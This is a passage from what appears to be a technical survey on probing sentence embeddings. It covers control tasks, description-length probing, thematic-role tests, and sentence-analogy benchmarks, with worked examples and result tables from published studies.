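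*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes almost perfectly predict a sentence's subject, verb and object from the sentence embeddings of two newer models, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The test was easy, with five possible verbs, 77 possible subjects and 77 possible objects. The labels were the words themselves, so every word in the test also had to appear in training. The result is good evidence that these embeddings preserve a simple sentence's main words and their positions, but it is little evidence about the longer sentences in the standard tasks.

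In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), probes on language models became less accurate as related words were further apart and as the syntax became more deeply nested. At a depth of ten, the probe did about as well as distances in the model's original space, which require no training. Averaging over short and long sentences would hide this decline, so studies should report accuracy separately by sentence length and nesting depth.

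### Control tasks and probe selectivity

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs if their embeddings differ. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability directly. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising these arbitrary pairings.

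Probe selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$S=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose one probe for tense has an accuracy of 0.92 on the real labels and 0.85 on the control labels, for a selectivity of 0.07. Another has accuracies of 0.88 and 0.55, for a selectivity of 0.33. The first probe's accuracy on the real labels is higher, but it is weaker evidence that the embeddings encode tense, because that probe learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. The embeddings it was trained on may still encode tense.

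Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in percentage points:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the control task. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, as did penalising large weights at the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the usual way to restrain probes, but did not reliably help.

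Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the grammatical task and the control task.

That explanation also implies a weakness in the measure. Control accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe, because a probe can only memorise a word's arbitrary label if the word can be identified from its embedding. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that its own method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task. That result would usually be read as making it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests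 had suggested the opposite.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the embeddings, she needs few bits.

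In the version that is easiest to implement, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

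where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Sending the tense labels for 1,000 sentences takes 1,000 bits without a probe if the two tenses are equally common. If a probe trained on one set of embeddings gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 sentences, each remaining label takes 0.152 bits, for a total of about 237. If a probe trained on a second set needs 500 sentences to reach that probability, the total is 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the tense was easier to learn from the first set.

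Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong order. Description length, measured with an online code, gave the right order, with 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

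The method also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe scored 97.8% on a layer of ELMo and 95.7% on a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. Encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

A short description does not show which cue the probe uses. If "yesterday" appears in every past-tense sentence and no others, the labels will compress very well whether or not the embedding represents tense. Description length therefore complements carefully chosen test sentences and baselines but cannot replace them.

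### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Hewitt and Liang's approach favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If probing asks how much information a representation $R$ holds about a property $T$, the natural measure is their mutual information:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

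The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. The remaining uncertainty is not directly observable, but a probe $q$ supplies an upper bound on it, its cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$. It follows that

$$I(T;R)\geq H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and gives a tighter bound on the information in the representation. On this view, a weak probe only underestimates that information, and there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes memorising word meanings, which no one can work out from grammar alone.

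Taken to its logical conclusion, however, the argument makes probing pointless. If every sentence has a distinct representation, an ideal probe could identify the sentence from it and then derive any property, so the representation would hold exactly as much information as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. Some sentence embeddings are exceptions. For example, no probe can recover word order from a plain sum of word vectors.

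Their experiments show that real probes are far from ideal. In theory, BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower, even though each estimate used the best of 50 probes. In English, BERT reduced uncertainty more than the fixed vectors did, by an extra 4.4% of the total uncertainty for parts of speech and 12.2% for grammatical relations.

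The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a user can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this themselves and call for a precise definition of ease. Several followed:

- *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against the complexity of the probe and compares representations by the best trade-offs they allow.
- *Conditional probing* (2021) replaces mutual information with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract.
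- *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) puts no limit on the probe and instead asks how much it can learn from a limited amount of data.

For most work on sentence embeddings, the reply is convincing. People use these vectors because a cosine or a small classifier can work with them directly, so information that only a large network can extract has little practical use. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes by default and being cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds, since a complex enough probe may construct the property itself. A larger probe is still useful for interpreting negative results. When a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a nonlinear form. If a well-trained larger probe also fails, this is less likely but still possible.

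### Adapting control tasks to sentences

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because words recur. A probe can memorise an arbitrary label for "dog" and apply it when "dog" appears in the test set. But most sentences in a test set occur only once. If each sentence got its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over, and every probe would score about 0.5 on two equally common labels, however much it could memorise. Selectivity would then be the probe's accuracy minus 0.5.

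The arbitrary label therefore has to depend on something that recurs across sentences, and for a tense task the main verb is a good choice. A coin flip might assign label A to "open" and label B to "paint", so "The nurse opens the window" and "A thief opened the safe" would both get label A. A probe can then succeed only by recovering the verb from the embedding and remembering its label. Every verb should occur equally often in the past and the present, so that tense doesn't help with the control task.

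This design needs the same verbs in training and test, whereas a good tense test uses different verbs in each. The solution is to run the tense task twice, once with shared verbs to compute the probe's selectivity and once with new verbs to see whether the probe generalises.

Selectivity also depends on the number of verbs. A linear probe on 768 coordinates can fit any assignment of two labels to up to 769 points in general position. With only 50 verbs, even a linear probe might learn the control task perfectly, and its selectivity would then be low because the vocabulary is small. It is safer to use many hundreds of verbs, or to report how selectivity changes as their number grows.

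*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in a similar way. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives each position an arbitrary label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between state and label. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main analysis outscored the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

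The same shuffle works for sentences. Exchanging tense labels only among sentences with the same main verb preserves how often each verb occurs in the past tense. If a probe does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it has learned which verbs tend to be in the past tense rather than the tense of each sentence.

Nastase and Merlo found in 2024 that a network could recover a sentence's pattern of phrases after compressing its embedding to a few dimensions. A narrow bottleneck pushes the network to drop details that do not help with the task, such as most of the vocabulary. However, the probe can still be complex, because the layers before the bottleneck can perform a complicated computation. The network could also memorise sentences, since even five numbers can distinguish thousands of them. A suitable control would train the same network, with the same bottleneck, to group sentences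 by arbitrary labels assigned according to their main verbs. If the network learned the phrase patterns much more easily than these groups, that would be better evidence that the embedding makes phrase structure easy to extract.

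## Testing for who did what to whom

Thematic roles need more carefully built test sentences than tense does, because ordinary text offers many ways to guess them. In "The chef chopped the onion", the chef is the agent, but is also the grammatical subject, the first noun and the more likely of the two to do the chopping. A probe can label the chef correctly by detecting any one of these three cues.

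Good scores on natural text are therefore hard to interpret. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small language models, froze their transformer layers and trained linear probes to locate the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" The probes scored 36.4 to 44.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer (out of 100), compared with 24.2 to 26.1 when the frozen layers had random weights. Learning to predict words evidently taught the models something that helps to find participants. They may have learned thematic roles, or they may have learned which participants are plausible, for example that a dog is more likely than a park to take a walk.

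### Crossing role with position and construction

To remove plausibility as a cue, the researcher chooses reversible events, in which either participant could be the agent. Lawyers can save authors, and authors can save lawyers. Passives then separate role from position:

| Sentence | Lawyer's role | Lawyer's position | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | agent | first | active |
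| The author was saved by the lawyer | agent | second | passive |
| The author saved the lawyer | patient | second | active |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | patient | first | passive |

Position alone now gives the right role half the time, and so does voice. Together they still give it away. Let $p$ be 1 if the lawyer comes first and −1 otherwise, and let $v$ be 1 for an active sentence and −1 for a passive one. The lawyer's role, with 1 for agent and −1 for patient, is then

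$$r=p\,v$$

A linear probe cannot compute this product from $p$ and $v$, because any weighted sum of the two, with any threshold, classifies at most three of the four sentences correctly. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the embedding must contain more than separate records of position and voice. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the product from those separate records, so its success would be weaker evidence that the embedding contains more.

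Clefts and relative clauses break the rule. "It was the author who the lawyer saved" and "the author that the lawyer saved" are both active, yet the patient comes first. Patient-first sentences are the most informative, because a model that treats the first noun as the agent gets them wrong. *ROLECUE* (2026) therefore uses them to test vision-language models in six languages.

The test set should also include constructions and noun pairs absent from the probe's training data. *A Bag of Concepts?* crosses role with position over four constructions. Its probes on the last token scored 0.975 to 0.989 within the training pairs but below chance on new pairs.

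### The first controlled tests

Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed sentence sets of this kind for embeddings. In their main example, the classifier must identify sentences in which a professor recommends someone. The negative examples contain the same words, so "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" is a positive example and "the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended" is a negative one. Adjacent words can also mislead, as in "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", which contains the string "the school recommended" even though it is the professor who recommends the researcher.

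Their experiment was simpler than the proposal, using only active and passive sentences that contained the word "school". A linear classifier had to tell whether the school was the agent. Two kinds of averaged word vectors scored 47.98% and 48.57%, about chance, while Skip-Thought scored 91.15%. Ettinger and colleagues warned that with such simple sentences, a model that retains word order could succeed by using a simple heuristic. For example, detecting the phrase "by the school" would be enough to classify many of the passive sentences correctly.

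A follow-up, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), made the test harder. A program generated sentences with relative clauses and varied tense and voice, using only nouns for people and verbs that could take any of those nouns as agent or patient. The classifier received a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and had to decide whether the noun was the verb's agent. None of the noun-verb combinations in the test set appeared in training.

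The classifier needed a hidden layer for this. A linear one would add a fixed score for the noun to a fixed score for the sentence, and so would rank the sentences in the same order whichever noun it received. A second task, with the same kind of input, was to decide whether the noun came before the verb. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Embedding | Noun before verb | Noun is agent of verb |
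|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 92.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2 | 62.3 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 |
| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 |

In these encoders, all of which predate transformers, word order was easy to decode but roles were not. InferSent is the most striking case because it was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which ought to require knowing who did what. Skip-Thought's fall from 91% to about 63% suggests that much of its earlier success came from shortcuts, but the new task was also harder in other ways, since the noun and verb in question changed from item to item.

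### Four versions of one sentence

Denning and colleagues trained no probe in their first experiment. They compared similarities, using 94 base sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and four versions of each. The last column gives the word overlap with the base sentence, measured by the Jaccard similarity:

| Version | Roles | Construction | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 0.14 |
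| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | 0.67 |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | 1.00 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different | 0.11 |

If roles matter most to the representation, the synonym version should be closest to the base, followed by the passive, the reversal, and the version that changes everything. If construction matters and roles do not, the reversal should be closer to the base than the passive is. The critical comparison is therefore between the passive and the reversal.

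The four models were BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), which date from 2018 to 2023. The study used the pretrained models without fine-tuning. Denning and colleagues took BERT's vector for the opening marker and the other models' vectors for the final full stop, then standardised each coordinate against a large collection of sentences. Averaging the token vectors gave similar results.

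In all four models, the reversal was usually closer to the base than the passive was. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of sentence sets where this happens were 95 to 100% for BERT, 88 to 98% for GPT-2, 87 to 97% for Persimmon and 77 to 91% for Llama 2.

The 117 human participants showed the opposite pattern, rating the passive as clearly more similar to the base sentence than the reversal was (z = 9.27). Ratings did not differ reliably between the passive and the synonym version, or between the reversal and the version that changed everything, so they depended on roles and hardly at all on construction or wording. The four conditions together explained about a quarter of the variance in the ratings.

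In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) report a related contrast using brain recordings. Human brains captured sentence meaning beyond the meanings of the words, and language models behaved differently.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than roles do. Word overlap would explain the result equally well, because every model ranked the versions in the same order as the last column of the table, with the reversal most similar, followed by the passive, the synonyms, and the version that changed everything.

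Matching word overlap can change the outcome of such comparisons. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested instructions whose meaning had been reversed, such as "withhold the study drug" changed to "administer the study drug". Reversing an instruction moved the embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons with ordinary wording, but more in 29 of the 36 comparisons where overlap was held constant. The test sets were small and did not involve thematic roles, but the confound is the same.

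### What a similarity comparison can show

Even without that confound, the ranking would not show that the vectors lack role information. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, the first for the words, the second for the construction and the third for who is the agent:

- The lawyer saved the author: (10, 3, 1)
- The author was saved by the lawyer: (10, −3, 1)
- The author saved the lawyer: (10, 3, −1)

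The base has a cosine of 108/110, or 0.98, with the reversal and 92/110, or 0.84, with the passive. The reversal is much closer to the base, yet a probe that uses only the third coordinate identifies the agent every time. Role is linearly readable here but contributes little to overall distance. Nastase and Merlo give the same explanation for the mismatch they found between cosines and probing scores. They argue that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates, and cosine similarity does not apply those weights.

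A similarity comparison shows how much a property counts when every coordinate has its normal weight. It is more informative about encoding when the result favours roles. If a model places a sentence closer to its passive than to its role reversal, even though the reversal shares more words with it, something other than shared words must be responsible. Li and colleagues ran a looser version of this test on dedicated embedding models, with role swaps that exchange two random elements rather than always an agent and a patient.

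### Twelve constructions

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information that overall similarity might hide. The sentences describe one person giving something to another in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each construction appears once with the man as giver and once with the woman. There are 50 such sets, or 1,200 sentences in total.

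The constructions vary in three features: active or passive, "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and simple or cleft. Before training a classifier, Denning and colleagues compared the cosines of pairs with the same giver and pairs with opposite givers. The table gives the pairs that were more similar, by how many features differed:

| Features that differ | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
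|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | opposite | opposite | opposite | opposite | not tested |
| 1 | no difference | same | same | same | same |
| 2 | no difference | opposite | no difference | no difference | same |
| 3 | no difference | opposite | no difference | no difference | same |

The top row mostly reflects the design. Two different sentences in the same construction always have opposite givers and share every word. In the other rows, word overlap cannot favour either kind of pair, because swapping the giver and the recipient doesn't change the set of words.

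The three "same" entries for language models may therefore be evidence of roles, but noun order could also produce them. Of the 28 combinations of constructions that differ in one feature, 17 mention the giver and the recipient in the same order. Only one in eight of the combinations that differ in three features does so, because all of them involve a change of voice. A model that encoded only which person comes first would tend to put same-giver pairs closer in the second row and opposite-giver pairs closer in the last, as GPT-2 does.

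People favoured the pairs with the same giver in every row they were tested on. The result in the last row is less certain because a coding error limited that part of the study to 12 of the 50 sentence sets.

### Searching subsets of hidden units

Denning and colleagues next trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that can give each coordinate a different weight, to tell whether two sentences had the same giver. Its input was one sentence's vector subtracted from the other's. They trained it on 10 of the 12 constructions, tested it on the remaining two, and repeated this for all 66 ways of choosing those two.

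Many accuracies were reliably above chance, but most were below 0.6. The best layer was the fifth in GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Its accuracy ranged from 0.995 on some held-out constructions to 0.32 on others, and on nearly 35% of the splits it was at chance or worse. A classifier with no useful cue would score near chance, so 0.32 suggests that this one had learned a cue, perhaps noun order, that predicted the opposite answer in the new constructions. If the classifier had been tested only on the constructions it was trained on, such a cue could have been mistaken for role information.

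The order of subtraction matters for anyone repeating this test. If one coordinate is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is, the difference is 0 for two sentences with the same giver and either 2 or −2 for two with opposite givers. If both signs are equally common, no threshold on the difference classifies more than three quarters of a balanced set correctly, even though the coordinate encodes the giver perfectly. Scores as high as 0.995 indicate that Denning and colleagues avoided this problem. It is simpler to label single sentences, with one class for "the man is the giver" and another for "the woman is the giver".

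The modest accuracies are better evidence than the cosines against a robust linear code for roles, but they apply only to these four models and to the vector of one token. The classifier could also have missed a nonlinear code.

### Attention heads that track roles

Roles were easier to find in BERT's attention heads, the 144 parallel components that set how strongly each token draws on each other token. For each head, Denning and colleagues took ten attention weights between the participants, the verb and the object given, and trained the same kind of classifier on them. The other three models were unsuitable because their tokens cannot attend to later ones.

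The best head, in layer 11, reached 0.79, and its accuracy barely depended on the constructions:

| Features that differ | GPT-2, layer 5 vectors | BERT's best attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.784 |

In this head, across most constructions, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. For comparison, 70.3% of people gave higher similarity ratings to the same-giver pair when one or two features differed. That figure is only a rough benchmark, because nobody told the participants to classify anything.

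BERT therefore computes something close to thematic roles while processing a sentence, but its sentence vector may not contain them. The classifier received attention weights between words that the researchers had already located, whereas a sentence vector would have to encode both the relation and the words it connects. The result also does not show whether later layers use what the head computes.

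### Roles in the vectors of single words

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for role information in the vectors of the nouns themselves. They trained a small probe with 64 hidden units to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary annotated text. They then divided the test nouns by whether the word alone suggested the correct role.

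The probe was accurate in every layer when a noun had the role its meaning suggests. For other nouns, such as inanimate subjects, it was wrong in the early layers and became accurate only in the later ones. Most nouns in ordinary text have the expected role, so average accuracy is high in every layer and hides this difference.

Swapping the nouns gave a stricter test. The probes had to label the same words in sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef", and in the higher layers they labelled both versions with high accuracy. Approximate position was not enough to explain this, because accuracy on the hard nouns fell to near chance when Papadimitriou and colleagues trained new probes on sentences whose words had been shuffled by at most two places.

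These results concern grammatical roles. The probes were trained on subjects and objects of transitive clauses, where the subject is usually the agent. But in the passive "The onion was chopped by the chef", the subject is the onion, which is the patient. A probe that distinguishes "chef" as subject from "chef" as object therefore might not identify the chef as the agent of a passive.

Nor does role information in word vectors guarantee that pooling preserves it. Suppose each noun's vector is the sum of a word vector, $c$ for "chef" or $o$ for "onion", and a role vector, $a$ for agent or $p$ for patient. A probe could read the role from either noun without error. But adding the two nouns' vectors gives the same total whoever does the chopping:

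$$(c+a)+(o+p)=(o+a)+(c+p)$$

Mean pooling would then erase the roles that the probe had found. The roles survive pooling if a role's effect on the embedding depends on the word that fills it, as it does when word and role vectors are multiplied. McCoy and colleagues fit this kind of structure to a language model turning active sentences into passives.

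## Testing analogies between sentences

An analogy test checks whether an offset measured on one pair of sentences also works on another. It is the most direct test of the claim that a fixed offset corresponds to a fixed change of meaning, and it needs no trained probe.

### How the test works

The test uses four sentences, chosen so that $a$ relates to $b$ as $c$ relates to $d$:

- $a$: The nurse opens the window
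- $b$: The nurse opened the window
- $c$: The chef peels the onion
- $d$: The chef peeled the onion

Using the same letters for the embeddings, the researcher computes

$$p=b-a+c$$

and finds the candidate sentence whose embedding is nearest to $p$, usually by cosine similarity. The model passes if that sentence is $d$.

Mikolov and colleagues made this test popular in 2013 with word vectors. The standard version also excludes $a$, $b$ and $c$ as answers. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) includes this rule in its formula. Linzen objected in 2016 that the score depends on this rule, because the vector nearest to $p$ is often one of the three inputs.

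A two-dimensional example with straight-line (Euclidean) distance shows the problem. Let $a=(1,0)$, $b=(1,0.1)$, $c=(0,0)$ and $d=(0.05,0.25)$. The prediction is $p=(0,0.1)$, which lies 0.100 from $c$, 0.158 from $d$ and about 1 from $a$ and $b$. The nearest candidate is $c$, so the model fails. If $c$ is not allowed as an answer, $d$ is the nearest remaining candidate, and the same vectors count as a success.

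The direction of the offset is not at fault here. The offset from the first pair, $o=b-a=(0,0.1)$, has a cosine of 0.98 with the offset that the second pair needs, $t=d-c=(0.05,0.25)$, but it is too short. In general, $p$ is closer to $d$ than to $c$ only if

$$o\cdot t>\tfrac{1}{2}\|t\|^2$$

The offset must therefore move $c$ more than halfway to $d$, measured along the line between them. In the example, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.0325. The same condition applies to vectors of length 1 ranked by cosine.

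### The unchanged-input baseline and close distractors

Suppose the researcher skips the arithmetic and uses $c$ as the prediction. If $c$ is excluded as an answer, the nearest candidate in the example is $d$, at a distance of 0.255, so this method also passes. Its score over a test set is called the unchanged-input baseline. This is the share of analogies in which $d$ is the nearest permitted neighbour of $c$. Only the gain over this baseline is evidence for the offset. The baseline has to use the same candidates and exclusions as the test.

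If $c$ is a permitted answer, the baseline always returns $c$ and scores zero. Any correct answer then depends on the arithmetic, so this version of the test is stricter and easier to interpret.

The result also depends on the other candidates. In the example, $d$ is nearest to $p$ once $c$ is excluded because no other candidate is nearby. If "The chef peels an onion" had the embedding (0.05, 0.05), it would lie 0.071 from $p$, closer than both $c$ and $d$. A candidate set needs distractors like this one, which are near $c$ but lack the intended change, and distractors that have the change but are wrong in some other way, such as "The onion peeled the chef". That sentence has the same words as $d$, so averaging fixed word vectors gives both the same embedding.

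### Do similar edits have similar offsets?

Before looking for the fourth sentence, one can check whether sentence pairs with the same edit have similar offsets. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, took sentence pairs from two collections built for testing inference and kept those that differed by a simple edit, such as "man" changed to "woman" or "two" deleted from the start. They then kept only the 60 edits that occurred in at least 20 pairs, which left about 4,200 pairs. For each of seven embedding methods, they clustered the offsets without using the edit labels, then compared the clusters with the edits.

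They scored the match with the V-measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Offsets averaged 0.75 across the seven methods, from 0.65 for a version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to 0.91 for the first version of InferSent. Adding the two embeddings instead of subtracting them averaged only 0.25, so the sentences' topics alone do not explain the result. Edits to word order or punctuation produced the most scattered offsets. The offsets for some edits were hard to tell apart, such as those for deleting "two" and deleting "three".

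However, nearly all of these edits replace, add or delete particular words. Let $w$ stand for a fixed word vector. In an average over $n$ words, changing "man" to "woman" moves the embedding by

$$\frac{w_{\text{woman}}-w_{\text{man}}}{n}$$

whatever the rest of the sentence says. Offsets for the same word swap are then exactly parallel, even though the average knows nothing about sentence structure. Barančíková and Bojar acknowledge this problem for ELMo, the model they examined most closely, because they averaged its word vectors to represent each sentence. They did not include an average of fixed word vectors for comparison.

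A Czech follow-up used more varied changes. Zhang, Burian and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings*, worked with COSTRA, a dataset of 126 original sentences and almost 7,000 altered versions in 13 classes. They averaged the offsets for 80% of the sentences in each class, added the average to the original sentences behind the other 20%, and measured the cosine between the prediction and the true embedding. The two models were LaBSE and a multilingual version of MiniLM. These are some of the results:

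| Change to the original sentence | MiniLM | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| Made merely possible ("probably") | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Put in the past | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Put in the future | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Turned into nonsense by shuffling words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Altered minimally | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Given the opposite meaning | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Made more general | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The same procedure with shuffled class labels gave a baseline of 0.72 to 0.78. Most of these scores look good by comparison, but the high scores for minimal alterations are a reason for doubt. Minimal alterations have no shared meaning, so no single offset should represent them. They probably score high because the altered sentence was already close to the original. The study reports no unchanged-input baseline (here, the cosine between the original and altered sentences), so we can't tell from the table how much the offset contributed.

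In a second, more informative test, the researchers compared each prediction with all the altered versions of the same original sentence, which act as close distractors. On average, the prediction was closest to the intended class for 12 of the 13 classes in LaBSE and for nine in MiniLM. But some of this success may come from individual words. When the researchers trained classifiers to identify the class from the offset, the four easiest classes were prohibitions, possibility, past and future. Weighted word counts, which ignore word order, did comparably well on those four because the altered sentences contain words that indicate the class.

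### Retrieving the fourth sentence

Zhu and de Melo ran the full test on about a million analogies. To make the sentences, they inserted pairs from a well-known set of word analogies into templates, or changed a word's form in existing sentences. One pair is "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". Another is "It's possible to measure it" and "It's impossible to measure it". They scored each embedding method with and without the three inputs among the candidates:

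| Embedding | All analogies, inputs permitted | All analogies, inputs excluded | Semantic, inputs excluded | Syntactic, inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| InferSent, version 2 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| BERT-base, averaged | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT (BERT-base tuned for sentence similarity) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
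| Universal Sentence Encoder, transformer version | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Most of the transformers' success comes from the rule that excludes the inputs as answers. The Universal Sentence Encoder's score drops from 57% to 5% when the inputs are allowed. Zhu and de Melo suggest that $a$ and $b$ are usually so similar that adding their difference to $c$ has little effect, so the search amounts to finding the sentence most like $c$.

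Word averaging did better than every transformer in the study, whether or not the input sentences were allowed as answers. The highest score, 0.89 with the inputs excluded, came from another method built on fixed word vectors, which compresses their sequence with a discrete cosine transform. These results are to be expected because the sentences were made by swapping words, so a high score on this dataset is little evidence of anything beyond word vectors. More than four in five of the analogies in the semantic column concern capital cities, so it covers a narrower range than its name suggests.

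Zhu and de Melo built a second set of analogies from relations between whole sentences, such as entailment, negation and the change from active to passive. The candidate answers were the correct sentence and altered copies of it, with words deleted, masked or reordered, or with "not" inserted. InferSent did best with the standard formula. Transformers handled passives better than older recurrent networks but were weak on negation.

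The distractors differ greatly in difficulty. A model can reject "is the football" without using the offset, because it is not a sentence. The negation items are harder. In one, $c$ is "There is no boy hitting the football" and the correct answer is "A boy is hitting the football". The candidate "A boy is not hitting the football" means the same as $c$, so a model that returned $c$ unchanged would probably choose it. To answer correctly, the model needs an offset that reverses the meaning.

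### What happens when the candidates are close

Blain-Montesano and Langlais (2024), in *Testing proportional sentence analogies on SATS*, built a more balanced dataset. It has 32 relations with 50 sentence pairs each. Any two pairs from the same relation form an analogy, in either order, which gives $50\times 49=2{,}450$ analogies per relation and 78,400 in total. The relations fall into four groups:

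- **Lexical:** for example, past to future, or a numeral to the same number in words.
- **Syntactic:** for example, active to passive, or a statement to a question.
- **Semantic:** for example, a cause to its effect, or informal to formal wording.
- **Encyclopedic:** for example, a musician to their band. Many of these sentences are the opening lines of Wikipedia articles.

The basic candidate set was the 3,024 sentences in the dataset. The researchers also made 41,356 distractors by swapping two words in a sentence, deleting one or replacing one with a similar word. These are the accuracies of the standard arithmetic:

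| Embedding | No inputs, no distractors | Distractors added | Inputs permitted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| BERT | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Summed FastText word vectors | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The one dedicated embedding model in the table, all-mpnet-base-v2, has by far the best score in the first column and nearly the worst in the last. Its error on the analogy "Gene Simmons is to Kiss as Brad Delson is to Linkin Park" shows why. With the inputs excluded, the model found the sentence about Linkin Park. With the inputs allowed, it returned $c$, the sentence about Delson. When distractors were also added, it returned a garbled copy of $c$. More generally, when the arithmetic landed on a distractor, that distractor was a damaged copy of an input, not of the right answer.

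The summed word vectors scored zero because swapping two words leaves a sum unchanged. The swapped copy of $d$ therefore ties with $d$, and the swapped copy of $c$ keeps $c$'s vector among the candidates even though $c$ itself is excluded. When the inputs were allowed as answers and there were no distractors, the summed vectors had the best score in the table, with 40% on lexical relations and 46% on syntactic ones, but close to zero on the rest.

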